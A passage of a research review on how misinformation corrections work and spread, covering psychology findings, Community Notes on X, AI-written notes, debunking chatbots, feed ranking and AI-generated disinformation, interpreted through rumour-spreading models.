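People who accept a correction often keep reasoning from the falsehood. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read reports of a warehouse fire, one of which said that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders. A later report said the closet had been empty. Many participants still cited the paint or gas when explaining the fire, even if they remembered the correction.

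Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that the effect remaining after correction was equivalent to a d of about 0.1, which was barely statistically significant. Simmons's figure is about four times as large, and the 2017 meta-analysis gives 0.75 to 1.06. The size of the effect is clearly very uncertain, but all three sources report a remaining effect.

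People kept less of the false belief when corrections were coherent, fitted their worldview and came from the source of the original falsehood. The last condition doesn't help against disinformation, because the source is lying on purpose. Explaining in detail why a claim is wrong also helps, according to the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

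The models have no group for people who accept the correction but still partly rely on the falsehood. Most of them count anyone who accepts the correction as fully corrected, so the falsehood's final share of the population understates its remaining influence.

### The backfire effect

Fact-checkers used to worry that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, found that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. If this were common, corrections would create believers in the claims they were meant to refute.

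Corrections don't commonly backfire by strengthening the false beliefs they target. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 politically charged issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. More recently, *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* found that some Chinese students still believed a falsehood after a fact-check, but that the fact-check did not strengthen their belief.

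A related worry was that a correction makes a falsehood more familiar because it has to repeat it. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* compared several correction formats and found that showing people the false headline together with the true one reduced false belief for the longest time. Participants who saw both were better at recognising later that the claim had been corrected.

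Corrections could still backfire in the way Merlino and colleagues' model describes, by alerting some people to the dispute. Most experiments can't detect this because they show everyone the falsehood first.

Corrections can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested three existing strategies and three redesigned ones on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Prominent interventions lowered belief in false claims but also in true ones. This resembles the outcome in Di Ciocco and colleagues' model where most people end up believing neither message.

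### How long the effect lasts

In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) followed 6,983 people through two experiments. Fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. Porter and Wood could still detect most of their effects after more than two weeks. Both findings may be right, because an effect can lose most of its size and still be distinguishable from zero in a large sample.

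Researchers disagree about why the effects fade. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* links lasting change to memory, with people who recognise that a claim was corrected more likely to go on rejecting it. The summary from Song's laboratory, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), suggests that people still know the truth but don't have it in mind when they are browsing. Both explanations imply that reminders should help, and in the second experiment by Chae and colleagues, simple prompts about accuracy made the effects last significantly longer.

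In the models, people who forget fall silent or become ignorant again. But when a correction wears off, people go back to believing the falsehood, even if nobody spreads it to them again.

A rough calculation shows how much this relapse could weaken the effect of corrections. Suppose a correction persuades a quarter of the believers who see it, and four-fifths of those it persuades relapse within two weeks. The table shows the share of original believers who would hold the falsehood at any one time in the long run. The inputs are assumptions, and the calculation ignores any extra benefit from seeing a correction again.

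| How often each believer sees a correction | Share believing the falsehood | Share if relapse took ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 93% | 58% |
| Every 7 days | 76% | 24% |
| Every 2 days | 48% | 8% |

Making the effect of corrections last ten times as long does as much good as showing them ten times as often. A single fact-check could still matter a great deal if it arrives a few days before people vote or decide on a vaccine.

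### Belief, attitude and sharing

People can accept a correction to a politician's claim without changing their opinion of the politician. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) showed participants fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. Participants' factual beliefs became more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but their opinion of him did not measurably change. Correcting a falsehood that was meant to win votes may therefore not win those votes back.

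Longer exposure to corrections may have a larger effect. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* describes a trial by Bowles, Croke and colleagues with 8,947 Facebook users. For six months, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent participants three fact-checks every two weeks, as short text messages or as podcasts. Participants with a financial incentive to pay attention became better at telling true stories from false ones, including stories the fact-checks had not covered. Those who received text messages also reported following more of the government's COVID-19 advice and came to view the government more favourably.

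EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* reports that participants in the trial also became less willing to share social media content. But they did not check claims more often, and people without the incentive engaged much less with the fact-checks. In terms of Tambuscio and colleagues' hoax model, the fact-checks lowered the hoax's credibility, a, and left the checking probability, p_v, unchanged.

*Combating misinformation* tested nine other interventions on 33,233 Americans under identical conditions. Many made people better at telling true headlines from false or misleading ones, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what they would share. These were survey answers, and behaviour on a platform may differ.

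*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) measured behaviour directly, following accounts for four weeks before and after other users publicly corrected one of their posts and comparing them with similar uncorrected accounts. When the analysis was limited to first corrections, the only significant dips in misleading posts in the first ten days came on days six and seven. With a separate test for each of 28 days, one or two such dips would be expected by chance. The models assume that a spreader who meets the correction may stop spreading the falsehood, but these accounts apparently kept posting misleading content, though not necessarily the same claim.

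### Do people pass corrections on?

A correction can spread by itself only if people who accept it pass it on. Aruguete, Batista and colleagues (2024), in *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, come closest to measuring this. They showed 9,512 people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia a Facebook post that either confirmed that a vaccine worked against the Omicron variant of COVID-19 or rejected the claim that it did not. They asked whether people would like, share or comment on the post.

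In Argentina, 37.1% said they would do at least one of these when the post confirmed the truth, compared with 18.9% when it refuted the falsehood. The gap was 13 to 15 percentage points in the other three countries. Nearly all of this difference came from likes. Confirming posts significantly increased willingness to share only in Argentina, by about 4 points. Fact-checkers in Latin America still refute falsehoods four times as often as they confirm truths.

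These figures put a low upper limit on how many people would share the refutation. In the most favourable case of the earlier calculation from Hasan and colleagues' equations, 60% of hesitants went on to spread the correction, and each spreader created 1.3 new ones. If only 18.9% did, each spreader would create 0.4 new ones, and the correction would die out unless somebody kept paying to distribute it. Even the Argentine figure for confirmations, 37.1%, would give only 0.8. The other settings in the example are invented, so the proportional fall is more informative than the exact values.

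That survey sampled a cross-section of the public, not specifically people who had just discovered that a claim they believed was false. Such people might be more likely than average to tell others, or they might be too embarrassed to mention it. The models' predictions depend on which is true, but none of the large experiments described here measured it.

Corrections may also become less effective as people pass them on. Experiments in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom found that corrections written by ordinary users lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts by between 0.01 and 0.17 points on a four-point scale. That is far less than the 0.59 points on a five-point scale that Porter and Wood found for professional fact-checks. The APA statement cites evidence that a correction works equally well whether it appears to come from another user or from an algorithm, so professional fact-checks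 may work better because their explanations are more detailed.

### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can give everyone who asks a detailed explanation that addresses their own reasons for believing something. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of participants ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale.

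That quarter is one of the few published figures that resembles a conversion probability. An average drop can't serve as one, because a fall from 80 to 70 out of 100 might mean that everyone became slightly less sure or that one person in eight gave up the belief completely. Participants also said they were more willing to challenge others who believed the theory. The models depend on that behaviour, but this was only a stated intention.

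*Just the Facts* (2026) tested how much a debunking chatbot's effect depends on facts. In its first study, with 1,290 people, the standard chatbot lowered belief by 11.0 points out of 100, compared with roughly 17 in the 2024 study. A chatbot that had to argue without facts lowered it by 3.8, and one restricted to facts lowered it by 11.6. Among theories that a separate AI system had labelled false or mostly false, the drops were 13.4, 2.9 and 15.3 respectively. So about two-thirds of the standard chatbot's effect in the full sample depended on facts, and probably more when the theory was false. This favours truthful corrections, which should have more facts to offer.

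The dialogues don't seem to teach people to spot new falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people judged news items over a month, sometimes with a chatbot's help. They did better with help, but by the fourth week they had become worse at judging new items without it. The sample is small, and the result is better evidence that the dialogues build no lasting skill than that chatbots damage people's judgement.

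In the models, a dialogue works like the checking probability p_v, because its effect doesn't depend on how many neighbours are spreading the correction. The condition derived earlier from the hoax model therefore shows how many people would have to take part. For a hoax with a credibility of 0.5, if 10% of people forget about the subject each week, at least 22% of believers have to change their minds each week for the hoax to die out. If one dialogue in four succeeds, 89% of believers would need a dialogue every week. If only 1% of people forget each week, 8% of believers would need one. These calculated figures are optimistic, because the model assumes that everyone the chatbot persuades starts spreading the correction.

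The experiments also included only people who agreed to talk to a chatbot about their beliefs. Believers who would never start such a conversation are missing from the results, and they may include the most active spreaders.

### Seeing the same claim again

In most of the models, each contact with a spreader has the same chance of turning someone into a spreader, whether it is the first or the tenth. Experiments on the illusory truth effect suggest otherwise. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, and Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that this also makes them more likely to share it. *Illusory implications* found that even incidental exposure to an idea can lead people to believe it.

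In *Beyond the "Truth"*, Casanova and Alvarez (2026) looked for the same effect on Truth Social, a small platform popular with supporters of Donald Trump. They collected nearly 15 million posts from around the 2024 US election and identified 51,815 users who had received at least one false rumour about it. The share of users who had reposted a rumour rose steadily with the number of times they had been exposed to it, reaching nearly 10% after ten exposures. They concluded that each additional exposure makes a person substantially more likely to share a rumour.

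The data don't show this, because the curve is cumulative. It gives the share of people who have reposted a rumour by their tenth exposure, and that share would rise even if earlier exposures had no effect on how people responded to later ones. With a constant 1% chance of reposting at each exposure, the share would be 9.6% after ten exposures. If the chance rose from 0.5% on the first exposure to 1.4% on the tenth, or fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, the share would be 9.1%.

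The right test would be whether people who have not yet shared the rumour are more likely to share it at their tenth exposure than at their first. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who follow many rumour-spreading accounts see a rumour more often and are probably keener to share it anyway.

Casanova and Alvarez also simulated rumours that people take up only after a set number of exposures. Nearly 14% of the network took up the rumour even when they needed ten exposures. But the simulation assumes that exposures add up without fading, so it isn't evidence that they do.

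The laboratory evidence casts doubt on the models' assumption. If repetition matters, a message spreads slowly while it is rare, because few people hear it twice, and then speeds up. Clusters of friends, which slow a rumour in the simpler models, would help it spread by exposing people to it repeatedly. A correction would benefit from repetition too, as the reminders in Chae and colleagues' experiments did, but only if people see it as often as the falsehood.

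### Putting the findings into the models

The table matches the findings to the quantities in the models. The evidence is best for conversion and scarcest for the share of converts who then spread the correction, although the models are very sensitive to that share.

| Finding | Quantity in the models | Which message it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks make beliefs more accurate, with d around 0.3 to 0.4 | Conversion to the correction is above zero | Correction |
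| Corrected people still partly rely on the falsehood | Conversion is incomplete | Falsehood |
| Most of the effect can fade within two weeks | Forgetting, with a relapse into the falsehood that the models leave out | Falsehood, unless people get reminders |
| Few people say that they would share a refutation | Correction's reproduction number, R_C | Falsehood, strongly |
| Accounts go on posting misleading content after a correction | Rate at which spreaders of the falsehood change sides, γ | Falsehood |
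| Months of fact-checks improve judgement but not checking habits | Credibility a falls, checking probability p_v doesn't change | Correction, modestly |
| Dialogues with a chatbot reduce belief for at least two months | Checking probability p_v rises for people who take part | Correction, if enough believers take part |
| Repetition makes a claim seem truer | Transmission rate λ rises with the number of exposures | Whichever message people see more often |

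## Do corrections arrive in time and reach the people who saw the falsehood?

Even a persuasive correction does nothing for people who never see it and little for people who see it after passing the falsehood on. Most competing-rumour models avoid this problem by assuming that the correction starts at about the same time as the falsehood and travels over the same links. The best test of both assumptions comes from X (formerly Twitter), where researchers can record when people reposted a false post and when a correction appeared on it.

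### What the famous speed comparison measured

In Vosoughi and colleagues' Twitter data from 2006 to 2017, true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after allowing for the posting account's age, activity and number of followers.

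The true stories in these figures were news items that fact-checkers had investigated and found to be true, not corrections of the false ones. The figures therefore don't directly measure how readily people pass on a correction, and they aren't direct evidence that λF is well above λC. The survey evidence, in which few people said they would share a refutation, is weaker but more relevant.

Juul and Ugander's reanalysis, which compared true and false stories of equal reach, narrowed the finding further. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) reports Ugander's argument that restraining well-connected accounts, or flagging stories that had passed through long chains of people, would slow true and false news equally. He recommended making false news less infectious instead, for example by prompting people to think about accuracy before they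 share. In the models, that means leaving the network unchanged and lowering λF.

These studies describe a platform that has since changed its owner, its name and its feed. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, which covers the same period, reports that false rumours circulated for 149.6 hours on average and true ones for 71.6. A few late shares can extend how long a rumour circulates well after most of the sharing has finished, so a correction that arrives within those six days may still come too late for most of it.

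### A label travels with the falsehood

X corrects posts mainly through Community Notes. A contributor writes a short note on a post, and other contributors rate it. X displays the note under the post only if an algorithm finds that raters who usually disagree consider it helpful. Anyone who sees the post after that also sees the note.

In the models, a correction is a contagion, so it reaches people only through its spreaders. A label needs no spreaders. It travels over exactly the same links as the falsehood because it is attached to it, and it can't die out while the post is still circulating. The quantity that it changes is the falsehood's transmission rate:

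$$\lambda_F \;\rightarrow\; (1-m)\,\lambda_F \quad \text{from the moment the label appears}$$

If a label deters a share m of the people who would otherwise have shared the post, the falsehood's reproduction number falls to (1 − m)R_F. If that is below 1, the post starts to fade, whatever the value of R_C.

In other ways a label is weaker than a contagious correction. It creates no new spreaders of the truth, and it does not reach people who saw the post before the label appeared unless the platform notifies them. It also applies to only one post, so the same claim in a new post spreads at the full rate λF.

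### How much a note slows a post

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) followed 237,677 posts for which contributors had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. It matched posts whose notes X displayed with similar posts whose notes X didn't display, and compared how reposting changed in each group around the time of display. Displayed notes cut later reposts by 62.0% on average. The effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth. It also grew as the programme aged, from about 25% in its first two months to about 70% after 21 months.

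Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different method on posts from March to June 2023. They compared each post that displayed a note with a weighted mix of other posts that had followed the same path until the note appeared. After that point, reposts fell by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. The estimates of Chuai and colleagues for the same four months lie between 45.6% and 55.2%, so the two methods agree fairly well, and the difference from 62% probably comes from the period covered.

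Both comparisons rely on posts whose proposed notes failed to win enough support, and some of those posts may have been less clearly false. Both teams ran placebo tests, looking for an effect where there shouldn't be one, and found none.

m is smaller than these percentages, because each repost that a note prevents also prevents the views and reposts it would have led to. The figures from Slaughter and colleagues allow a rough correction. After a note, reposts were at 54% of their expected level and views at 86.5%, so reposts per view were about 38% lower than expected. In X's own randomised test, individual users were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a post with a note. If m is between 0.25 and 0.38, a note makes a falsehood fade only if the falsehood's reproduction number before the note was below about 1.3 to 1.6. A more contagious falsehood keeps growing, though more slowly, until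 it runs short of new people to reach.

A single value of m is also a simplification. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with notes spread through shorter chains of reposts than other posts that grew by the same amount. They suggest that notes have more influence on people who receive a post through a chain of reposts than on the author's followers, who may share the author's views or feel loyal. This fits the results of Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes cut reposts by 69.2% for accounts with fewer followers and by 55.8% for accounts with more. The effect was also smaller for posts about politics and health than for posts about other subjects.

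Notes can also prompt authors to delete their posts, which stops the posts from spreading altogether, as no label does. X users deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of posts without. To find out how much of this difference the notes caused, Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with posts whose notes scored just below it. They estimated that display doubled the odds of deletion.

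The review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that displayed notes provoke more angry and disgusted replies, and that some accounts gain likes and followers after receiving one. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes arriving more than 47 hours after a post were associated with 13.6% more growth in views and 27.0% more growth in replies, probably because the note drew attention to a post that people had stopped looking at.

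### Most of the spread comes first

In the data of Chuai and colleagues, posts that eventually displayed a note took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. The notes appeared after a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 61.4 hours.

Slaughter and colleagues sorted posts with notes into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column of the table shows the share of reposts that were still to come when the note appeared, calculated from their figures by dividing the fall in all reposts by the fall in later reposts.

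| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Late notes deter a smaller share of potential sharers, but the bigger problem is that fewer potential sharers remain. Across all posts with notes, one estimate is that notes reduced total reposts by 11.6%, while Chuai and colleagues put the reduction at 15.3%. Dividing each figure by the same team's estimate of the percentage fall in reposts after a note appears gives about 25%, so roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the typical note arrived.

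The 15.3% may understate the effect on total volume. Chuai and colleagues also report an average of 1,793 reposts per post with a note, against a predicted 2,239 without one, a fall of 20%. The 15.3% is probably an average of each post's own percentage, which counts small posts as much as large ones. Chuai and colleagues estimate that reposts would have fallen by 53.1% if X had displayed every note two hours after the post.

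View counts are the best evidence of whether the correction reached the people who saw the falsehood. Posts with notes in the study by Slaughter and colleagues received 2.73 million views on average, counted up to 48 hours after the note appeared. The note prevented about 160,000 views, or 13.5% of those still to come. About 1.7 million of the 2.73 million views, or 63%, therefore came before the note appeared. So the models' assumption of shared links holds for labels only for the later and smaller part of the audience.

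These figures describe only posts that received a note, which most did not. Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed 10.1% of proposed notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 10.0% of 437,396 notes up to July 2024 were displayed at some point. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared as their ratings changed, so about 7% of all the notes stayed on display. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health never collected enough votes for a verdict. The 90% of notes that stay hidden are not all missed corrections, since some are wrong and others dispute opinions.

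X displayed notes on 36,073 of the posts that Chuai and colleagues studied. If each note prevented 446 reposts, the average they found, the total would be roughly 16 million. The posts in the study received 431 million reposts, so notes would have cut the spread of posts that somebody had challenged by about 4%. This estimate leaves out misleading posts that nobody challenged.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) contrasts two results from Chuai's group, a reduction of about 61% in one analysis and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another. These results may be compatible, because a note can have a large effect on what happens to a post afterwards and still make an overall difference that is too small to detect easily.

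### Fact-checkers, lower ranking and Meta's change of policy

Under a programme Facebook started in 2016, professional fact-checkers rated stories, and the platform labelled the false ones and ranked them lower in people's feeds. The label lowers λF. Lower ranking reduces the number of people each spreader reaches, which has much the same effect as lowering k for that story.

In experiments, fact-checkers' labels reduce belief in false posts and people's stated willingness to share them. Ranking false posts lower may work better. Facebook said in 2018 that doing so cut a story's future views by more than 80% on average, though outsiders could not check that figure. Slaughter and colleagues found a reduction of 13.5% for notes, which X attaches without changing a post's ranking.

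Professional fact-checks often take many hours or even days, though, according to Chuai and colleagues. If Facebook posts fade as fast as those on X, 11% of the sharing is still to come on the second day, and cutting that by 80% would prevent about 9% of the total. That is twice as much as a note added at the same age would prevent, but much less than a note added on the first day would.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end this programme in the United States and use notes from users instead. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on X's notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that TikTok and YouTube had taken up similar systems by autumn 2026. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) describes the model as adopted on some platforms and still a pilot on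 others.

According to the 2025 review of community moderation, neither X nor Meta automatically shows a post to fewer people once it has a note. For American users of Facebook and Instagram, Meta's change therefore replaced a measure that limited how many people saw a falsehood with one that mainly limits how many pass it on. However, people may trust notes more than fact-checks. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which half of American adults, and 70% of Republicans, said fact-checkers were biased.

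Volunteer note writers still draw on the work of professional fact-checkers. Miller and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that notes on claims fact-checkers had already documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checks and fewer appear, note writers will have fewer to cite.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, which only human contributors rate. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested this division of labour three months earlier. AI can therefore speed up the writing of notes, the first of the two stages that cause the delay. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* found a median of 10.4 hours until somebody wrote a note and another 7.2 hours of voting.

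Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

The AI notes started late because X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. When a post had both AI and human notes, the human note came first 66% of the time, and early notes collect more ratings. But raters of all political leanings rated the AI notes higher on average, with an advantage of about 10 percentage points among moderates. The AI notes still scored higher when Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post. Raters also tagged the AI notes as less opinionated and better sourced than the human ones.

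Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, though its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. It proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human ones. The daily number of notes on display rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

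That growth mainly improves coverage. Faster writing can't remove two delays in timing. The first is the time before users notice a problem. X offers posts to AI writers in several feeds, based on how many users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned the post. In the largest feed, which includes posts that a single user has questioned, the median post is 185 minutes old when it appears. In the smallest, which requires several explicit requests, it is 604 minutes old.

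The second delay is rating. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), successful notes are displayed a median of 6.2 hours after they are written. Posts take three hours to enter the largest feed, so the total delay is about nine hours even if the AI writes instantly. By then, the average post has received well over half of its reposts. Raters' attention is also limited, and Arora and colleagues argue that AI writers shift the main bottleneck from writing notes to evaluating them. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for display.

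The Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor, to save raters' time. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X has also run since February 2026. X's chatbot Grok drafts a note, and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

These results measure whether raters accept AI notes, not whether the notes are true. Allen and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite, judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes were written before X admitted AI writers. The Community Writer learns from past ratings what raters find helpful. Agreement on a note between raters who disagree about politics is a good safeguard against slant, but a weaker one against a plausible factual error that neither side has the knowledge to spot.

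AI notes also do best when the facts are already documented. Li and Bakker found the largest advantages on health and conspiracy theories, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics, where a falsehood benefits most from a slow correction.

### Asking a chatbot

Users of X can also tag Grok under a post and ask, for example, whether the post is true. The answer doesn't have to wait for raters, so it can appear while the post is still new. Like the chatbot dialogues described earlier, asking Grok raises the checking probability p_v in the hoax model.

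A chatbot's answer reaches fewer people than a note does because it sits among the replies, where most people who scroll past the post will probably never look. However, X uses questions to the chatbot as a signal that a post may need a note, so a question can eventually lead to a note shown to everyone.

Nobody checks the chatbot's answer before other users read it. The Community Writer's filters give some idea of how much this could matter. In June 2026 the Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest feed but submitted notes on only 8,981 of them, about one in nine, whereas the chatbot answers everyone who asks. Of the submitted notes, 946 were displayed. The filters reject drafts mainly because raters are unlikely to find them helpful, so a rejected draft isn't necessarily false.

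### When the same claim comes back

A correction that misses one peak of attention to a story may still arrive before the next. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, tracked about 2 million tweets on 123 stories and found between 1 and 31 peaks of attention per story. Partly true stories came back most often, and falsehood had a smaller effect. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because only nine stories were classed as partly true, and partial truth and falsehood together explained little of the variation. In most competing-rumour models, a message rises once and then settles or dies out unless something from outside revives it.

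Arora and colleagues studied how often notes written for X could be reused on another platform. They searched 12.8 million posts on Bluesky, a smaller rival, for 340 claims that had received notes on X in the last week of May 2026. They found at least 140 of the claims, in 916 posts. For 438 of those posts, the note already existed when the post appeared, so in principle the correction could have been shown from the first view. For two-thirds of the rest, a note became available within a day.

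This is the closest that any measured system comes to the models' assumption of an early correction, but matching notes to posts is hard to automate. When the team's software decided that a note applied to a post, it was right 72.6% of the time. The other notes would have appeared on the wrong posts, and readers who often saw irrelevant notes might stop reading them. X already reuses notes on posts that contain the same image or video, where matching is easier. Notes on text can also go out of date. For example, a note saying that an official has not resigned becomes wrong if the official later resigns.

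### Models fitted to platform data

Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), fitted a model inspired by the study of infectious disease to 10.5 million tweets about false claims during the 2020 US election. They simulated measures that platforms and researchers commonly propose, including removing posts, banning accounts, limiting the reach of fast-growing posts and nudging people to share less. They concluded that no measure was likely to work well alone, but several together could reduce misinformation substantially.

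A simple calculation shows how slowing the spread of a post can make a later note or removal more effective. Suppose a post receives half of its remaining reposts every six hours, and a note cuts later reposts by 62%. A note at hour 2 then prevents 49% of all reposts, close to the 53.1% that Chuai and colleagues estimated from real posts. Suppose also that the platform can halve the speed of sharing, for example by making people confirm each repost, without changing how many people eventually share the post. The table shows what happens if the note appears, or the post is removed, at hour 9.

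| Measure | Share of reposts prevented |
|---|---|
| Slower sharing alone | 0% |
| Note at hour 9 | 22% |
| Removal at hour 9 | 35% |
| Slower sharing and a note at hour 9 | 37% |
| Slower sharing and removal at hour 9 | 59% |

In this example, slower sharing prevents no reposts on its own, but it makes a note or a removal nearly 70% more effective because more of the audience has yet to see the post when the correction arrives. Without that slowing, removal at hour 9 prevents only about a third of the reposts, because the rest have already happened.

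The gain depends on the note still arriving at hour 9. Slower sharing could also delay the note, because X offers a post to AI writers sooner if users question it sooner, and raters have to come across a note before they can rate it. If halving the speed of sharing also doubled the time taken to produce the note, the note would appear at hour 18 of a post that now circulates for twice as long, and the share prevented would go back to 22%. As in the earlier delayed-correction example, slowing the falsehood helps only with the part of the delay that doesn't depend on how fast it spreads. Slower sharing therefore helps corrections that depend on research more than those that depend on the crowd noticing the post.

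A model fitted to one event is much weaker evidence. Mazzoli, Re and colleagues (2018), in *Agent Based Rumor Spreading in a scale-free network*, simulated a hoax about the Occupy Wall Street protests that had spread on Twitter. A correction appeared about twenty minutes later but never spread widely enough to overtake the hoax. In their simulation, people alert those who tried to convince them, and the hoax still prevailed. Since they chose the settings to reproduce what had happened, the simulation can't confirm why it happened. The event itself suggests that delay isn't the only reason corrections fail, because this one was very fast by the standards of Community Notes.

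A newer paper, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), models the feed as well as the people. It rebuilds the recommendation algorithm that X published in 2023 and calibrates a simulation with posts from the 2024 US election. The algorithm scores a post by adding up the predicted probabilities of a user's various reactions, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Because the score is a sum, many quick reactions can make up for a lack of replies. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of reactions to posts that linked to unreliable sites and 46.4% of reactions to posts that linked to reliable ones.

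In an invented example, one post has a 1% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 20% of a like, and scores 0.285 on these three reactions. A second post, with chances of 2%, 1% and 5%, scores 0.305 and ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the scores would be 0.200 and 0.135, and the first post, which draws more quick reactions, would rank higher.

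Li and Gao found that adjusting the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of unreliable posts, and sometimes increased it. In their simulation, it worked better to hold back any post that the algorithm predicted would draw too few replies and quotations. This moved exposure away from unreliable posts without reducing total engagement.

This rule needs no verdict on whether a post is true, so it lowers the number of people a falsehood reaches from its first minute and avoids the delay that weakens every kind of correction described above. But X has not tested it on real users, who could change their behaviour in response, and Li and Gao judged posts by the sites they linked to, not by whether each claim was false. A false post that starts a long argument in its replies would easily pass the rule's test.

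## How far does AI-generated disinformation spread, and whom does it persuade?

AI could help a disinformation campaign put out more falsehoods, word each one in many ways, make them more persuasive, or run more accounts to spread them. These changes affect different parts of a competing-rumour model, and greater persuasiveness most clearly raises the transmission rate λF. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly strong on persuasiveness, weaker on spread, and thin on varied wording and extra accounts.

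### Fakes that users recognised as AI

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compares AI-generated posts on X with other misleading posts. It covers 82,076 posts that received a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. The study used a language model, Gemma 3, to find notes that described the content as AI-generated, and classified posts from these notes rather than from the posts themselves. This identified 6,024 posts, or 7.3%. Three people checked samples of the model's labels, including those for topic and tone, and agreed with 83–99% of them, depending on the label.

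On average, the AI-generated posts got 40% more views than the other misleading posts, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes. After Drolsbach and colleagues allowed for differences in subject, format and account, the gaps shrank to 12%, 16% and 19%. By a rough calculation from their averages, AI-generated posts drew about 10% of the 168 billion views of misleading posts in the data.

This gives little reason to raise λF by much. The nearest measure of λF here is reposts per view, which was about 3% higher for AI-generated posts than for the others on the adjusted figures, but 17% lower on the raw figures. AI-generated posts had an advantage mostly because more people saw them. A small difference in λF can also add up along a chain of reposts. If each repost leads to 0.9 further reposts on average, raising that number by 1.4% produces 16% more reposts in total. If each leads to only 0.5, the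 number has to rise by about 7% to produce the same increase.

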